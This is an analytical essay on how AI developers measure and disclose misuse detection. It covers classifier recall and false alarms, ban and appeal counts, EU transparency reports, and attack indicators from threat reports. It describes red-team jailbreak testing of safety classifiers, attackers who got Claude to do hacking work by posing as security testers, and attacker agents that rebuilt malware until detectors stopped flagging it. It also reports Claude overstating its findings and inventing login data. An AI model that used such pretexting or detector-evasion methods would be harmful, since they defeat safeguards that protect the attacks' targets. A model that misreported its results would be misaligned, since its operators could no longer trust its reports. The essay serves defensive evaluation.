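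To estimate recall with planted accounts, testers open ordinary-looking accounts and imitate real misuse without telling the reviewers. If the detectors catch 150 of 200, estimated recall is 75%, give or take six percentage points for chance. This assumes that the testers behave like real attackers and that nothing identifies their accounts as tests, such as a company network address or a brand-new payment card. If testers copy last year's cases, the test will mostly measure how well the company catches attackers who use those older methods.

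In a **random audit**, reviewers examine a random sample of accounts that the detectors did not flag. Because misuse is rare, the sample can easily miss it. In the worked example, the lower threshold leaves 100 malicious accounts among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so reviewers who examine 10,000 of them have about a 90% chance of finding none. Finding none would be weak reassurance, because it is statistically compatible with up to about 3,000 missed accounts, which would put recall as low as 23%.

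Auditors can find more missed misuse with the same effort by concentrating on accounts that scored just below the threshold. If 50,000 accounts fall in that band and a random sample of 5,000 includes eight malicious ones, the whole band probably contains about 80. Auditors still need to sample accounts with lower scores, because those will include the attackers who fooled the detector completely. Audits also depend on the provider having kept records to review and on reviewers being able to recognise misuse, which is doubtful for dual-use science.

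In something close to an audit, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The review is valuable because it includes harmless work, which threat reports normally leave out. But Anthropic did not report how many accounts it examined, how it chose them or how many of the worrying efforts its detectors had already flagged. The last number would have given a rough estimate of recall for this group of users, who are probably more careful than most.

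**Comparing two detection channels.** Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A provider can do the same with two ways of finding attackers. Suppose its classifiers find 300 malicious accounts, tips from outside lead to 100, and 60 accounts appear on both lists. The classifiers found 60 of the 100 tipped accounts, which suggests that their recall is about 60%. If 300 is 60% of the total, there are about 500 malicious accounts:

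300 × 100 ÷ 60 = 500.

The two channels together found 340 different accounts out of an estimated total of about 500, which leaves about 160 undiscovered. Because of chance variation alone, the total could be between roughly 430 and 570.

The calculation assumes that both channels cover the same service over the same period, that every listed account is malicious, and that staff can tell when two entries refer to the same account. Most importantly, it assumes that being found by one channel doesn't change an account's chance of being found by the other. This is often false, because careless attackers are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious accounts, half of them run by careful people whom neither channel ever catches. The lists could still contain 300 and 100 accounts, with 60 in common, and the formula would give 500. When both channels are more likely to catch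 careless attackers, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

Providers already have some of the data they would need. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report came to light through tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and the other from OpenAI. Anthropic does not report whether its own detectors had flagged either operation before the tip arrived. If it recorded this for every tip, it would know how many operations both its detectors and outside tips had found.

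In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 child-safety reports based on fingerprints of known material and 2,018 based on its classifier for new material. These categories are separate by design, so readers can't see how much of the known material the classifier would also have caught. Anthropic could publish that share as an estimate of the classifier's recall on known images, though new images may be harder to detect.

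### How long detection takes

A detector with excellent recall is of limited use if the ban comes three months after the first prohibited request. That delay has three parts: the time until a flag, the time from the flag to a person's decision, and the time from the decision to the ban. A slow flag suggests a weak detector, while a slow decision suggests too few reviewers.

Threat reports rarely give dates for any of these, though readers can sometimes work out a minimum delay. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards. In one, a former editor at the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce political news and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025, so Anthropic removed the account at least two months after the vote. In another, a network of about 70 fake news sites published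 near-identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, at least 11 weeks before Anthropic disrupted it. Anthropic acted at an earlier stage in other cases. In June 2026, for example, it banned a commercial surveillance firm's account while the firm's platform was still being piloted.

How quickly a provider needs to act depends on the attack. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. A ban after 24 hours would have been too late in the first case but might have spared many targets in the second. For the fastest attacks, only blocking individual requests is likely to help, and Anthropic has introduced this for cyber misuse on its most capable models.

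Averages can hide slow cases. If five investigations take 1, 2, 3, 40 and 90 days, the median is 3 days and the mean is 27. A provider could publish the median along with the time within which it completed 90% of investigations. Even these figures would make the provider look faster than it is, because they leave out attackers who haven't been caught.

### The figures developers have published

Most published figures on detectors come from technical papers. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, the 2025 forerunners of the two-stage system described above, screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI, another developer, built to detect cyber misuse.

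| Detector | False alarms | Success against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers | Refused 0.38% of live traffic, according to Cunningham and colleagues | 13 serious weaknesses found in 695,000 test queries, in a later retest |
| Anthropic's two-stage system | Flagged 0.05% of live traffic | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 test attempts |
| Google DeepMind's probes | Weighted most heavily in setting the threshold | About as accurate as much costlier Gemini classifiers in tests |
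| Reflection AI's probe | At most 5% of difficult but harmless validation conversations | Caught 93.1% of harmful passages in tests |

The 0.05% is the most informative of these figures because it comes from live traffic. Like the 5% that Anthropic gave for Fable 5, it includes correct flags, so false alarms can't exceed 0.05% of traffic, but the figure doesn't measure recall. Readers can use it to estimate an upper limit on precision if they assume a rate of misuse. If one exchange in a million sought help with such a weapon, at most one flag in 500 could be correct. The fall from 0.38% also overstates what the two-stage design achieved. In the paper's comparison of successive systems, the previous generation refused 0.073% of live traffic, and a two-stage version without probes, which used more compute, refused 0.036%. The main gains of the final design were lower compute use and greater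 resistance to attack.

As with Fable 5, specialists can face a much higher false-alarm rate than the service-wide average. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original paper on the method, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink, but a provider ought to report false alarms separately for the professions most likely to face them.

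The success figures come from testers and don't measure recall, the share of real misuse that the system catches. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the two-stage system. They found one technique that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and none that worked on all eight. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but the result depends on who is trying. Experts outside the paid testing programme found universal techniques against the earlier version, which had no probes.

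Reflection AI's 93.1% looks more like recall. Its probe outperformed a text classifier built on Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which scored 72.7% on the same test, even though the probe is cheaper to run. But the 93.1% counts passages within conversations, while the 5% counts whole conversations, so the two can't be combined to calculate precision. A language model also labelled the data and left out passages it couldn't label with confidence, so the score covers only passages that were clear to that model, whereas much real cyber work is ambiguous.

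Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks on their company's model and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. That is fair if the system withholds the answer until the probe has finished, but if the text appears as the model writes it, the user may already have read the useful part. Cunningham and colleagues gave similar credit for late flags in some of their tests, and they warn that doing so may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

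Kramár and colleagues disclose limits on how far their test results carry over. Probes trained on short conversations did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design. Even the improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector. Adaptive attackers are the people Google most needs to catch in Gemini, where it has since deployed probes of this kind.

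Neither these papers nor the threat reports described so far give a detector's recall on real misuse, the precision of its flags or bans, the share of traffic it examines in each product, or the usual time from first prohibited request to ban. Anthropic publishes ban totals, but they don't provide any of these figures.

### What a detector's record could look like

A provider could publish most of the missing figures without describing a single attack. For the detector that caught the freight fraudster, an invented entry might run as follows:

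> From January to June, our phishing detector examined 80% of exchanges. This included all exchanges in the chat product, most through the developer interface and none under zero data retention. The detector flagged 10,900 accounts, and reviewers confirmed that 900 were malicious. An outside firm planted 200 test accounts in the traffic the detector examines, and it caught 150 of them. We banned half of the confirmed accounts within two days of their first phishing request, and nine in ten within 30 days. We lowered the detector's threshold in April.

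A reader could work out from this that about 8% of flags were correct and that the detector missed a quarter of the staged attempts. A business with zero data retention would learn that nobody was checking its traffic for phishing, and might start checking for stolen keys itself. Anyone who noticed a jump in flags that spring would know that the new threshold might be the cause, rather than a wave of phishing.

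## Bans and appeals: what enforcement counts show

Many investigations end in a ban, the part of enforcement for which Anthropic publishes counts. Every six months, it reports how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many of those succeeded.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
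| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, nearly eight times the rate of the previous six months. Appeals rose almost as fast, while reversals rose about 25-fold.

### What counts as a ban

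For the first two periods, the only ground Anthropic gave for enforcement was breaking its usage policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its supported region policy, which lists the countries where it offers its products. The same total could now include the freight fraudster and a student in Moscow who uses Claude to check her chemistry homework.

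This makes it unsafe to compare the first two totals with the last two. But the new wording doesn't prove that Anthropic changed what it counts, because its terms already barred use from some regions. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from those regions kept getting access, for example through subsidiaries in other countries.

The wording can't explain the jump in 2026 either, because it was the same in the previous six months. Anthropic may have enforced its regional rules more strictly, detected more misuse or had more users. The appeal rate hardly changed, which is weak evidence against throwaway accounts making up most of the extra bans. If they had, the rate should have dropped, because their owners would have little reason to appeal.

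Serious attackers probably make up a small part of these totals. Guru and colleagues' study of a year of cyber bans covered only 832 accounts, while Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in half of that year. The study left out cases with too little detail, but those omissions probably don't explain such a large gap.

A breakdown by reason would settle much of this, and Anthropic already breaks down its child-safety reports by detection method on the same page. The child-safety figures also show how a count can grow when detection changes. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when the only detection method it described was matching uploads against known material. In the next six months, when it said it also used classifiers, it reported 5,005.

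OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 and several hundred government requests for user data, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. A ban total would need to be broken down by reason, because OpenAI also deactivates accounts whose owners fail to complete an identity or age check. Customers in Italy, for instance, have 60 days to prove their age.

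### Why reversals don't measure mistakes

In late 2025, 3.3% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded. This differs from Anthropic's false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate accounts it bans. The reversals include a mistaken ban only if the user appealed and a reviewer agreed with them.

Suppose a share *a* of wrongly banned users appeal, and a share *s* of their appeals succeed. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, then

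wrongful bans = reversals ÷ (*a* × *s*).

Anthropic publishes neither share, and the answer depends heavily on both.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Implied wrongful bans, late 2025 | Implied wrongful bans, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 3,800 (0.3% of bans) | 93,000 (0.8%) |
| 10% | 50% | 34,000 (2.3%) | 840,000 (7.4%) |
| 5% | 20% | 170,000 (12%) | 4.2 million (37%) |

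All three rows fit the published numbers. People have many reasons not to appeal. For example, they may have used a free account that they can replace in a minute, or they may assume that nobody will read their appeal. Even an innocent user may lose, because the company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal, possibly on the same evidence.

The rise in successful appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. Bans for using Claude from an unsupported region might also be easier to overturn, since users may be able to prove where they live.

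A low success rate for appeals can mean that a company made few wrongful bans, since people who did break the rules also appeal and reviewers should reject them. It can also mean that reviewers uphold the company's decisions without checking them properly. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, draws a much firmer conclusion, treating the nine in ten appeals that failed as a sign that Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand innocent people than miss one offender.

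A provider could measure its mistakes directly by having outside reviewers reassess a random sample of bans. To keep the reviewers from just agreeing with the company, it could mix in accounts it had not banned and hide which were which. If 60 of 2,000 bans turned out to be wrong, the error rate would be about 3%, give or take 0.8 percentage points. At that rate, 11.4 million bans would include roughly 340,000 accounts banned by mistake.

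Even this would only give the share of bans that are wrong. Calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of legitimate accounts, which Anthropic's page does not include. By contrast, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports an average of about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the European Union for the six months to September 2026, but OpenAI has not published a worldwide ban total to compare with such a figure.

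Outside reviewers would also help because a provider has money at stake in these decisions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) covers a filing Anthropic made before its planned share sale. Customers Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The filing doesn't show how many of these customers Anthropic banned. A count of banned accounts can't show this either, because it treats a free account the same as a company that spends millions.

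### Users who say a ban was wrong

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost their accounts after proving their identity with a Russian passport. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. He used his account partly for work. Anthropic blocked him as soon as he uploaded the passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans.

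Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, relied on the users' own posts, and Anthropic had not commented on the complaints. Nationality may not be the whole explanation, because some people with Chinese passports passed the same check and China is also an unsupported country. But Anthropic's regional policy restricts where people can use its products and doesn't mention citizenship, so if the passports caused these bans, the users broke no published rule.

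The user in Georgia published the notice he received. In it, Anthropic cited "a large number of signals" that violated its usage policy and said its team had reviewed them, but it did not name any. He could not tell whether Anthropic suspected him of fraud, hacking or living in an unsupported country, so he had little to argue against in an appeal.

It is also unclear how the claimed human review could cover so many accounts. Spending five minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026 would take 950,000 hours, or more than 900 people working full time for those six months. Reviewers can move faster when they close hundreds of linked accounts at once, as they might with a reseller's. Still, it seems unlikely that a person looked closely at most of these accounts, and Anthropic could publish the share that were reviewed this way.

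OpenAI has acknowledged wrongful bans. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on the company's forum, its support staff confirmed that a known issue had left some accounts "incorrectly deactivated". Users there complained that OpenAI was rejecting their appeals without explanation. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, support staff referred to a "mass suspension event" in 2026 and wrote that OpenAI had since reported the affected accounts as resolved. When a company restores accounts in bulk after a fault, no one has won an appeal, so a count of successful appeals could leave out even a large mistake.

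Other complaints are plausible but impossible to confirm from outside. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter of security staff reported losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the CVs of people who test companies' defences by attacking them. Such CVs are full of hacking terms, so an automated detector could easily misread them. The recruiter also suspected that no person had read the appeal, because other users had received the same rejection word for word, but this is weak evidence because human reviewers use templates too.

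A better notice would name the rule, give the approximate date of the activity and state whether a person had reviewed the case. The recruiter at least knew the category, "Cyber Abuse", and could offer an explanation that addressed it.

### What the European reports add

The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish data on how they moderate content, including their use of automation. OpenAI and Anthropic each published their figures in spreadsheets that follow an official template, along with a short accompanying document.

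Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only some features of Claude.ai, its chat service. According to the overview, several classifiers can monitor a conversation at once, each for a different kind of harm, but it gives no figures for how often they are right. Anthropic also notes that the template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai, and says it provided data where applicable and reasonably practicable.

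OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* has only two sentences on automated moderation, which state that OpenAI uses both automated tools and people, with human oversight and other safeguards to reduce mistakes. The letter is more useful on how to read the data. OpenAI records warnings as suspensions, so counting every "suspension" as a lost account would overestimate how many people lost access. OpenAI also counts each action separately when one piece of content leads to several, such as removing the content and closing the account.

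The response times need similar care, because OpenAI's figure for each broad category of harm is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory had. If a category had two subcategories, one with 1,000 reports and a median of 1 hour and the other with two reports and a median of 99 hours, the published figure would be 50 hours.

OpenAI's report for 2024 had a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", but it gave no error rate. OpenAI said that account terminations typically followed human review, and that a new version of its moderation model did 42% better on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. That curve shows how precision changes as the threshold moves to catch more misuse, and a larger area is better. A 42% gain could mean a rise from 0.35 to 0.50 or from 0.60 to 0.85, and neither would show how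 many users OpenAI wrongly flags at the threshold it uses.

Outsiders can test some parts of the process. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a test from September 2025. The group's researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers from ChatGPT through OpenAI's form for EU users. They got a response to only one report in 20. The test was small, but it measured how often reports go unanswered, which a count of completed actions would miss.

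Google, Microsoft and Meta report accuracy figures under the same law for their social media platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the figures for the second half of 2025.

| Platform (owner) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Meta) | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram (Meta) | 100% | 97% | 73% |
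| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| YouTube, user content (Google) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements (Google) | 98% | 96% | 99.96% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. This is why Facebook can report a rounded accuracy of 100% while its automated systems miss almost half of what they should catch.

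The other columns are more informative, but they are the companies' own figures and some look doubtful. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its systems catch 15 of every 10,000 items that break its rules. The figure may reflect an unusual way of calculating recall rather than poor detection. Trujillo and colleagues also found that YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but its entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions showed about 170,000. A shared template evidently doesn't guarantee comparable numbers. Still, platforms far larger than Claude have published precision and recall figures, and an AI developer could do so with a note on how it calculated them.

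### Scoring today's disclosures

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI companies should publish transparency reports like those of social media companies. One reason they gave is that chatbot conversations are private, whereas much of what people post on social media is public, so researchers can study harmful content there without the company's help. They wanted the reports to cover misuse, bad advice that users rely on, and harmful material that nobody asked for, such as false accusations against real people.

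For each kind of harm, they asked companies for four things. OpenAI and Anthropic have met these requests unevenly for misuse.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm and explain how the company detects it | Mostly met: public policies and a general account of its classifiers | Mostly met: public policies and a list of detection methods |
| Report how often it occurs | Barely met: counts of bans and child-safety reports, which include only what Anthropic found | Barely met: counts of child-safety reports and of moderation actions in the EU |
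| Describe enforcement and analyse how well it works | Partly met: worldwide bans, appeals and reversals, without reasons or an analysis | Partly met: a description of warnings, bans and appeals, without worldwide totals |
| Describe safeguards and analyse how well they work | Partly met: detailed tests of some classifiers | Partly met: refusal tests and one relative improvement in moderation |

The second request is the hardest to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a company can estimate how often something happens from a small sample of conversations. Software could pick out the conversations on a relevant topic, and people could judge those. Sampling works well for common problems. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would measure a harm that occurs in 1% of them to within about 0.2 percentage points. But it would probably miss very rare harms, as random audits of accounts would.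 Companies could therefore report how often chatbots give bad medical advice much more easily than how often users try to make a weapon.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also anticipated why companies would resist. Experts and reviewers for many languages cost money, usage data might help competitors, and a report could reveal that a company handles harm badly. They replied that the expense was justified, that more competition would benefit consumers, and that secrecy would damage a company's reputation once people recognised the value of transparency.

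The last of these replies has held up worst. 新智元 put Anthropic's ban total in its headline, while OpenAI publishes no such total. A company that discloses more than its rivals can therefore end up looking worse. As a fallback, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that lawmakers require the reports, which would at least expose every provider to the same headlines.

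## Attack traces and techniques: what defenders can use

Banning the freight fraudster stops him from using one developer's model, but the freight company still has to find out whether any of its staff have typed their passwords into his fake login page. Its security engineer needs traces of the attack to do that.

Suppose the defender receives the domain the fraudster used. She searches email and web logs for it and finds that a clerk visited it on 5 March. She resets the clerk's password, checks what the account did afterwards and blocks the domain. This might take an hour, and she doesn't need to know that the fraudster used AI.

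But her search can go back only as far as the company's logs, and the block stops working once the fraudster moves to a new domain. To defend against the technique itself, she could look for sign-ins from unfamiliar devices, or move staff to passkeys, which don't work on a copied login page. Both would also work against other fraudsters who use the technique, but they take longer to set up than a block, and the sign-in search will flag some employees who have just bought a phone.

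### Twelve traces of a hotel Wi-Fi campaign

On 31 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a Russian espionage campaign that it calls CaptiveCrunch. The attackers manipulated traffic on guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues to send travellers to fake sign-in pages or fake software updates that installed malware. Microsoft published 12 indicators (four domains, six network addresses and two file hashes) and ready-made log searches, some for the indicators and others for behaviour.

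| What a defender looks for | How attackers can escape it | What it is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of a malware file | Build a new version, which their control panel makes easy | Finding machines that received the old version |
| A domain or network address | Register or rent another | Finding past connections in old logs |
| The malware's default file name | Choose another name when building it | Finding every version that kept the default |
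| A program or archive that appears within two minutes of joining a guest network | Change how or when the malware arrives | Finding versions nobody has seen before, along with some harmless downloads |
| Sign-ins by a method meant for devices that can't show a normal login page | Find another way in | Blocking the method stops this attack from any domain |

The traces were fairly recent when published. Microsoft had first seen nine of the 12 in July, and their median age was about three and a half weeks. The oldest, a network address, dated from 27 February, so a company that keeps logs for only 30 days could not have checked most of the period in which the attackers may have used it. Microsoft didn't say when it had last seen each trace, so readers can't tell which were still in use.

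The sign-in method has lasted much longer. The attackers start a sign-in themselves and persuade the victim to approve it on a genuine Microsoft page. Microsoft links the method to operations by the same Russian group going back to August 2024, nearly two years before the report. It advises companies to block the method wherever they don't need it.

One of the searches Microsoft published compares a fragment of a web address with a field that holds only domain names, so as written it would probably find nothing. Customers can spot and fix the mistake because they can read the search, but they would have to trust a statement such as "we have deployed detections."

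### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a largely autonomous hacking campaign from that year but contains nothing that a defender could search for. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and judged it to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as staff of security firms testing their clients' defences.

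The report divides the campaign into six phases, from choosing a target to handing over access, and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It lists types of tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, but names no specific ones. It contains no domains, addresses, file hashes or ATT&CK numbers. Anthropic was already familiar with ATT&CK, since its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) used ATT&CK tactics to describe another Chinese attacker.

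Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts, and published about seven weeks later, on 13 November. The ATT&CK study by Guru and colleagues dates the disruption to November, which makes Anthropic look much slower to act and much faster to publish than it was. Anthropic notified affected organisations directly "as appropriate", so the delay may have done little harm to the targets it knew about. Public indicators would mainly have helped organisations that Anthropic didn't know about, such as any that the group attacked from the same servers without using Claude.

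Anthropic's report quickly drew complaints. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report had no indicators and described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. The technology site The Stack quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who listed what such reports normally contain: domains, file hashes, ATT&CK numbers, the tools the attackers used, the origin and date of phishing emails, and recommendations. Others questioned Anthropic's motives and its attribution of the campaign to China.

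Beaumont's second point slightly weakens his first, because a well-defended company loses less from the missing indicators if existing detections catch these tools. But Anthropic didn't name the tools, so the company can't check whether its detections cover them.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted more specifics. She asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how the chains of agents worked, where the model made things up, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. She suggested publishing prompts, code samples, failures and friction points.

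Anthropic had answered some of this in general terms. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that didn't work, but it gave no rate for either. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the software that directed Claude was the hardest part and needed people. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. The 80% to 90% figure covers tactical work, so it presumably leaves out building that software.

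Klein replied to the complaint about indicators by saying that Anthropic had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He said they were "not something that we wanted to share with the general public", so Anthropic chose to leave them out of its report. A hospital or parts supplier without an agreement still had no indicators to search for.

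The Stack pointed out that five weeks before Anthropic's report, the security company Volexity had published indicators and techniques for another group with suspected links to China. Volexity had to infer that the group used a language model from clues such as nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. Anthropic could see the use of AI directly but published none of the traces. Defenders would have learned most from a report that included both the traces and direct evidence of how the attackers used AI.

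### What Anthropic published in September 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic published far more. For the network of fake dating apps, it listed three domains and some of their subdomains, a network address, a server hosted on Google Cloud, ten brand names and the package names of two apps. A package name is the unique label a phone uses to identify an app. A company that manages its employees' phones could search for these names in minutes, but the network had more than 20 apps, so two names cover only a small part of it. Anthropic sent details of the accounts that published the apps directly to Apple and Google, which can remove the apps.

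The network address is mainly useful to other AI developers, because it belonged to a proxy that carried the operation's requests to AI models. Anthropic observed it in April, about five months before publishing it.

The hacking cases also have lists of attackers' network addresses, Telegram groups and places where they stored stolen data. For SECOMS64, the spying program that an Iranian user built with Claude's help, the indicators include traces on infected computers and patterns in network traffic. Anthropic also published a sample of the roughly 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency, and made the full list available separately. An appendix lists reusable instructions that attackers wrote for their AI agents. Few companies could search their logs for these instructions, but another AI developer could compare them with activity on its own service.

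A short comment can make an indicator much more useful. One ShinyHunters affiliate registered a domain that imitated the French national police. Anthropic explained that the domain was probably branding for a shop selling stolen card details, not phishing bait. An engineer who finds the domain in her company's logs therefore knows that an employee may have visited a criminal shop, which calls for a different response than a stolen password would.

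Malware names are harder to use because companies can give the same program different names. Anthropic named seven programs belonging to GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, and linked the group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks to Microsoft's CaptiveCrunch report. One of the seven, CloudSyncSvc, is probably the campaign's main program, which Microsoft calls CornFlake, because CornFlake poses as "Cloud Sync Service" on infected computers. The attackers also have several names. Microsoft calls them Storm-2945 and considers them part of a larger group, Midnight Blizzard. A short table of equivalent names would save readers from working this out themselves.

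### When attackers rebuild malware automatically

One argument for leaving indicators out is that they go stale. The best evidence is Anthropic's account of GTG-20006, a group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until nothing flagged it, then placed the new version on disposable servers for use in attacks. Other automated workflows registered domains and set up the servers that sent phishing emails. People intervened mostly to refine the agents' instructions.

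This makes hashes, domains and addresses easy to replace. The malware could also stop a victim's security software from receiving updates, so a newly published detection might never reach an already infected computer.

Other attackers can make network addresses nearly useless for blocking. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a case from Google's September 2026 report in which attackers broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents there to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents changed network addresses without human help, and their traffic came from the victim's own addresses. Any list of those addresses would arrive too late, and companies that used it might block the victim.

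Defenders can still use old indicators to find past break-ins. GTG-20006 stole email records from at least eight organisations, and others would presumably want to know, even months later, if the group had taken theirs. The control panel that Microsoft examined can replace a running copy of the malware with a new version, so the old file may no longer be on an infected computer, but the logs could still show its arrival and connections.

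It is also unclear how quickly the indicators became outdated, because Anthropic doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt the malware, how long a rebuild took or how often the new version escaped detection on victims' machines. It claims only that capable attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having hit more than 20 organisations. That overstates the evidence, because Anthropic's figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance.

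If indicators lose value within days, that is a reason to publish them sooner. Anthropic's public account of GTG-20006 came out more than a month after Microsoft's. The group used Claude to modify the malware, so some new versions may have passed through Anthropic's systems before any victim received them. That may have given Anthropic an unusually early chance to act. Anthropic doesn't report whether it gave security companies traces of these versions in time to be useful.

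Detecting techniques instead of indicators helps, but attackers adapt to that too. Microsoft found comments in the group's password-stealing program about its own detection signatures and how the code avoided them. The program also evaded one of Microsoft's behaviour-based detections. Blocking the sign-in method is more robust because the attack needs it, whatever the malware looks like.

### What 832 banned accounts asked for

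Counts of attack techniques can help defenders decide which ones to prepare for first. The most detailed public counts for AI misuse come from Guru and colleagues' June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts. They wrote a summary of each account, extracted the techniques it described and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics, which are broad goals such as gaining access or stealing data.

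| What attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts | Could the victim detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% | No, because it happens on the attacker's side |
| Disguising files or code | 65% | Sometimes, once a file arrives |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% | Often, by monitoring that computer |
| Weakening security software | 55% | Often |
| Moving between computers in a network | 6.5% | Often |

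Defenders therefore can't observe the most common activity. AI developers are much better placed to detect it, which is another reason for them to share what they find.

The percentages describe what people used Claude for, which may differ from what they did in their attacks. Attacks on cloud services and company login systems are common in real break-ins but appear less often in the study. Attackers may have done that work without Claude, or Claude may have refused to help. Moving staff away from cloud security because of these figures would be a mistake.

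Because the study left out accounts with too little detail, it probably over-represents long, well-recorded activity. It also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one person can hold many accounts. The Bangladeshi fake-news producer had 29 accounts, and a hacker with as many could be counted as 29 actors.

### Why the share of risky accounts rose

As Guru and colleagues acknowledge, better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher. It could even produce the whole rise without any change in what attackers do. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious accounts in each half of the year, of which 330 are medium risk or higher. In the first half the company catches 30% of both groups, so 33% of the accounts it catches are medium risk or higher. In the second half it improves its detectors and catches 78% of the riskier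 accounts, but still only 30% of the rest:

(330 × 0.78) ÷ (330 × 0.78 + 670 × 0.30) ≈ 56%.

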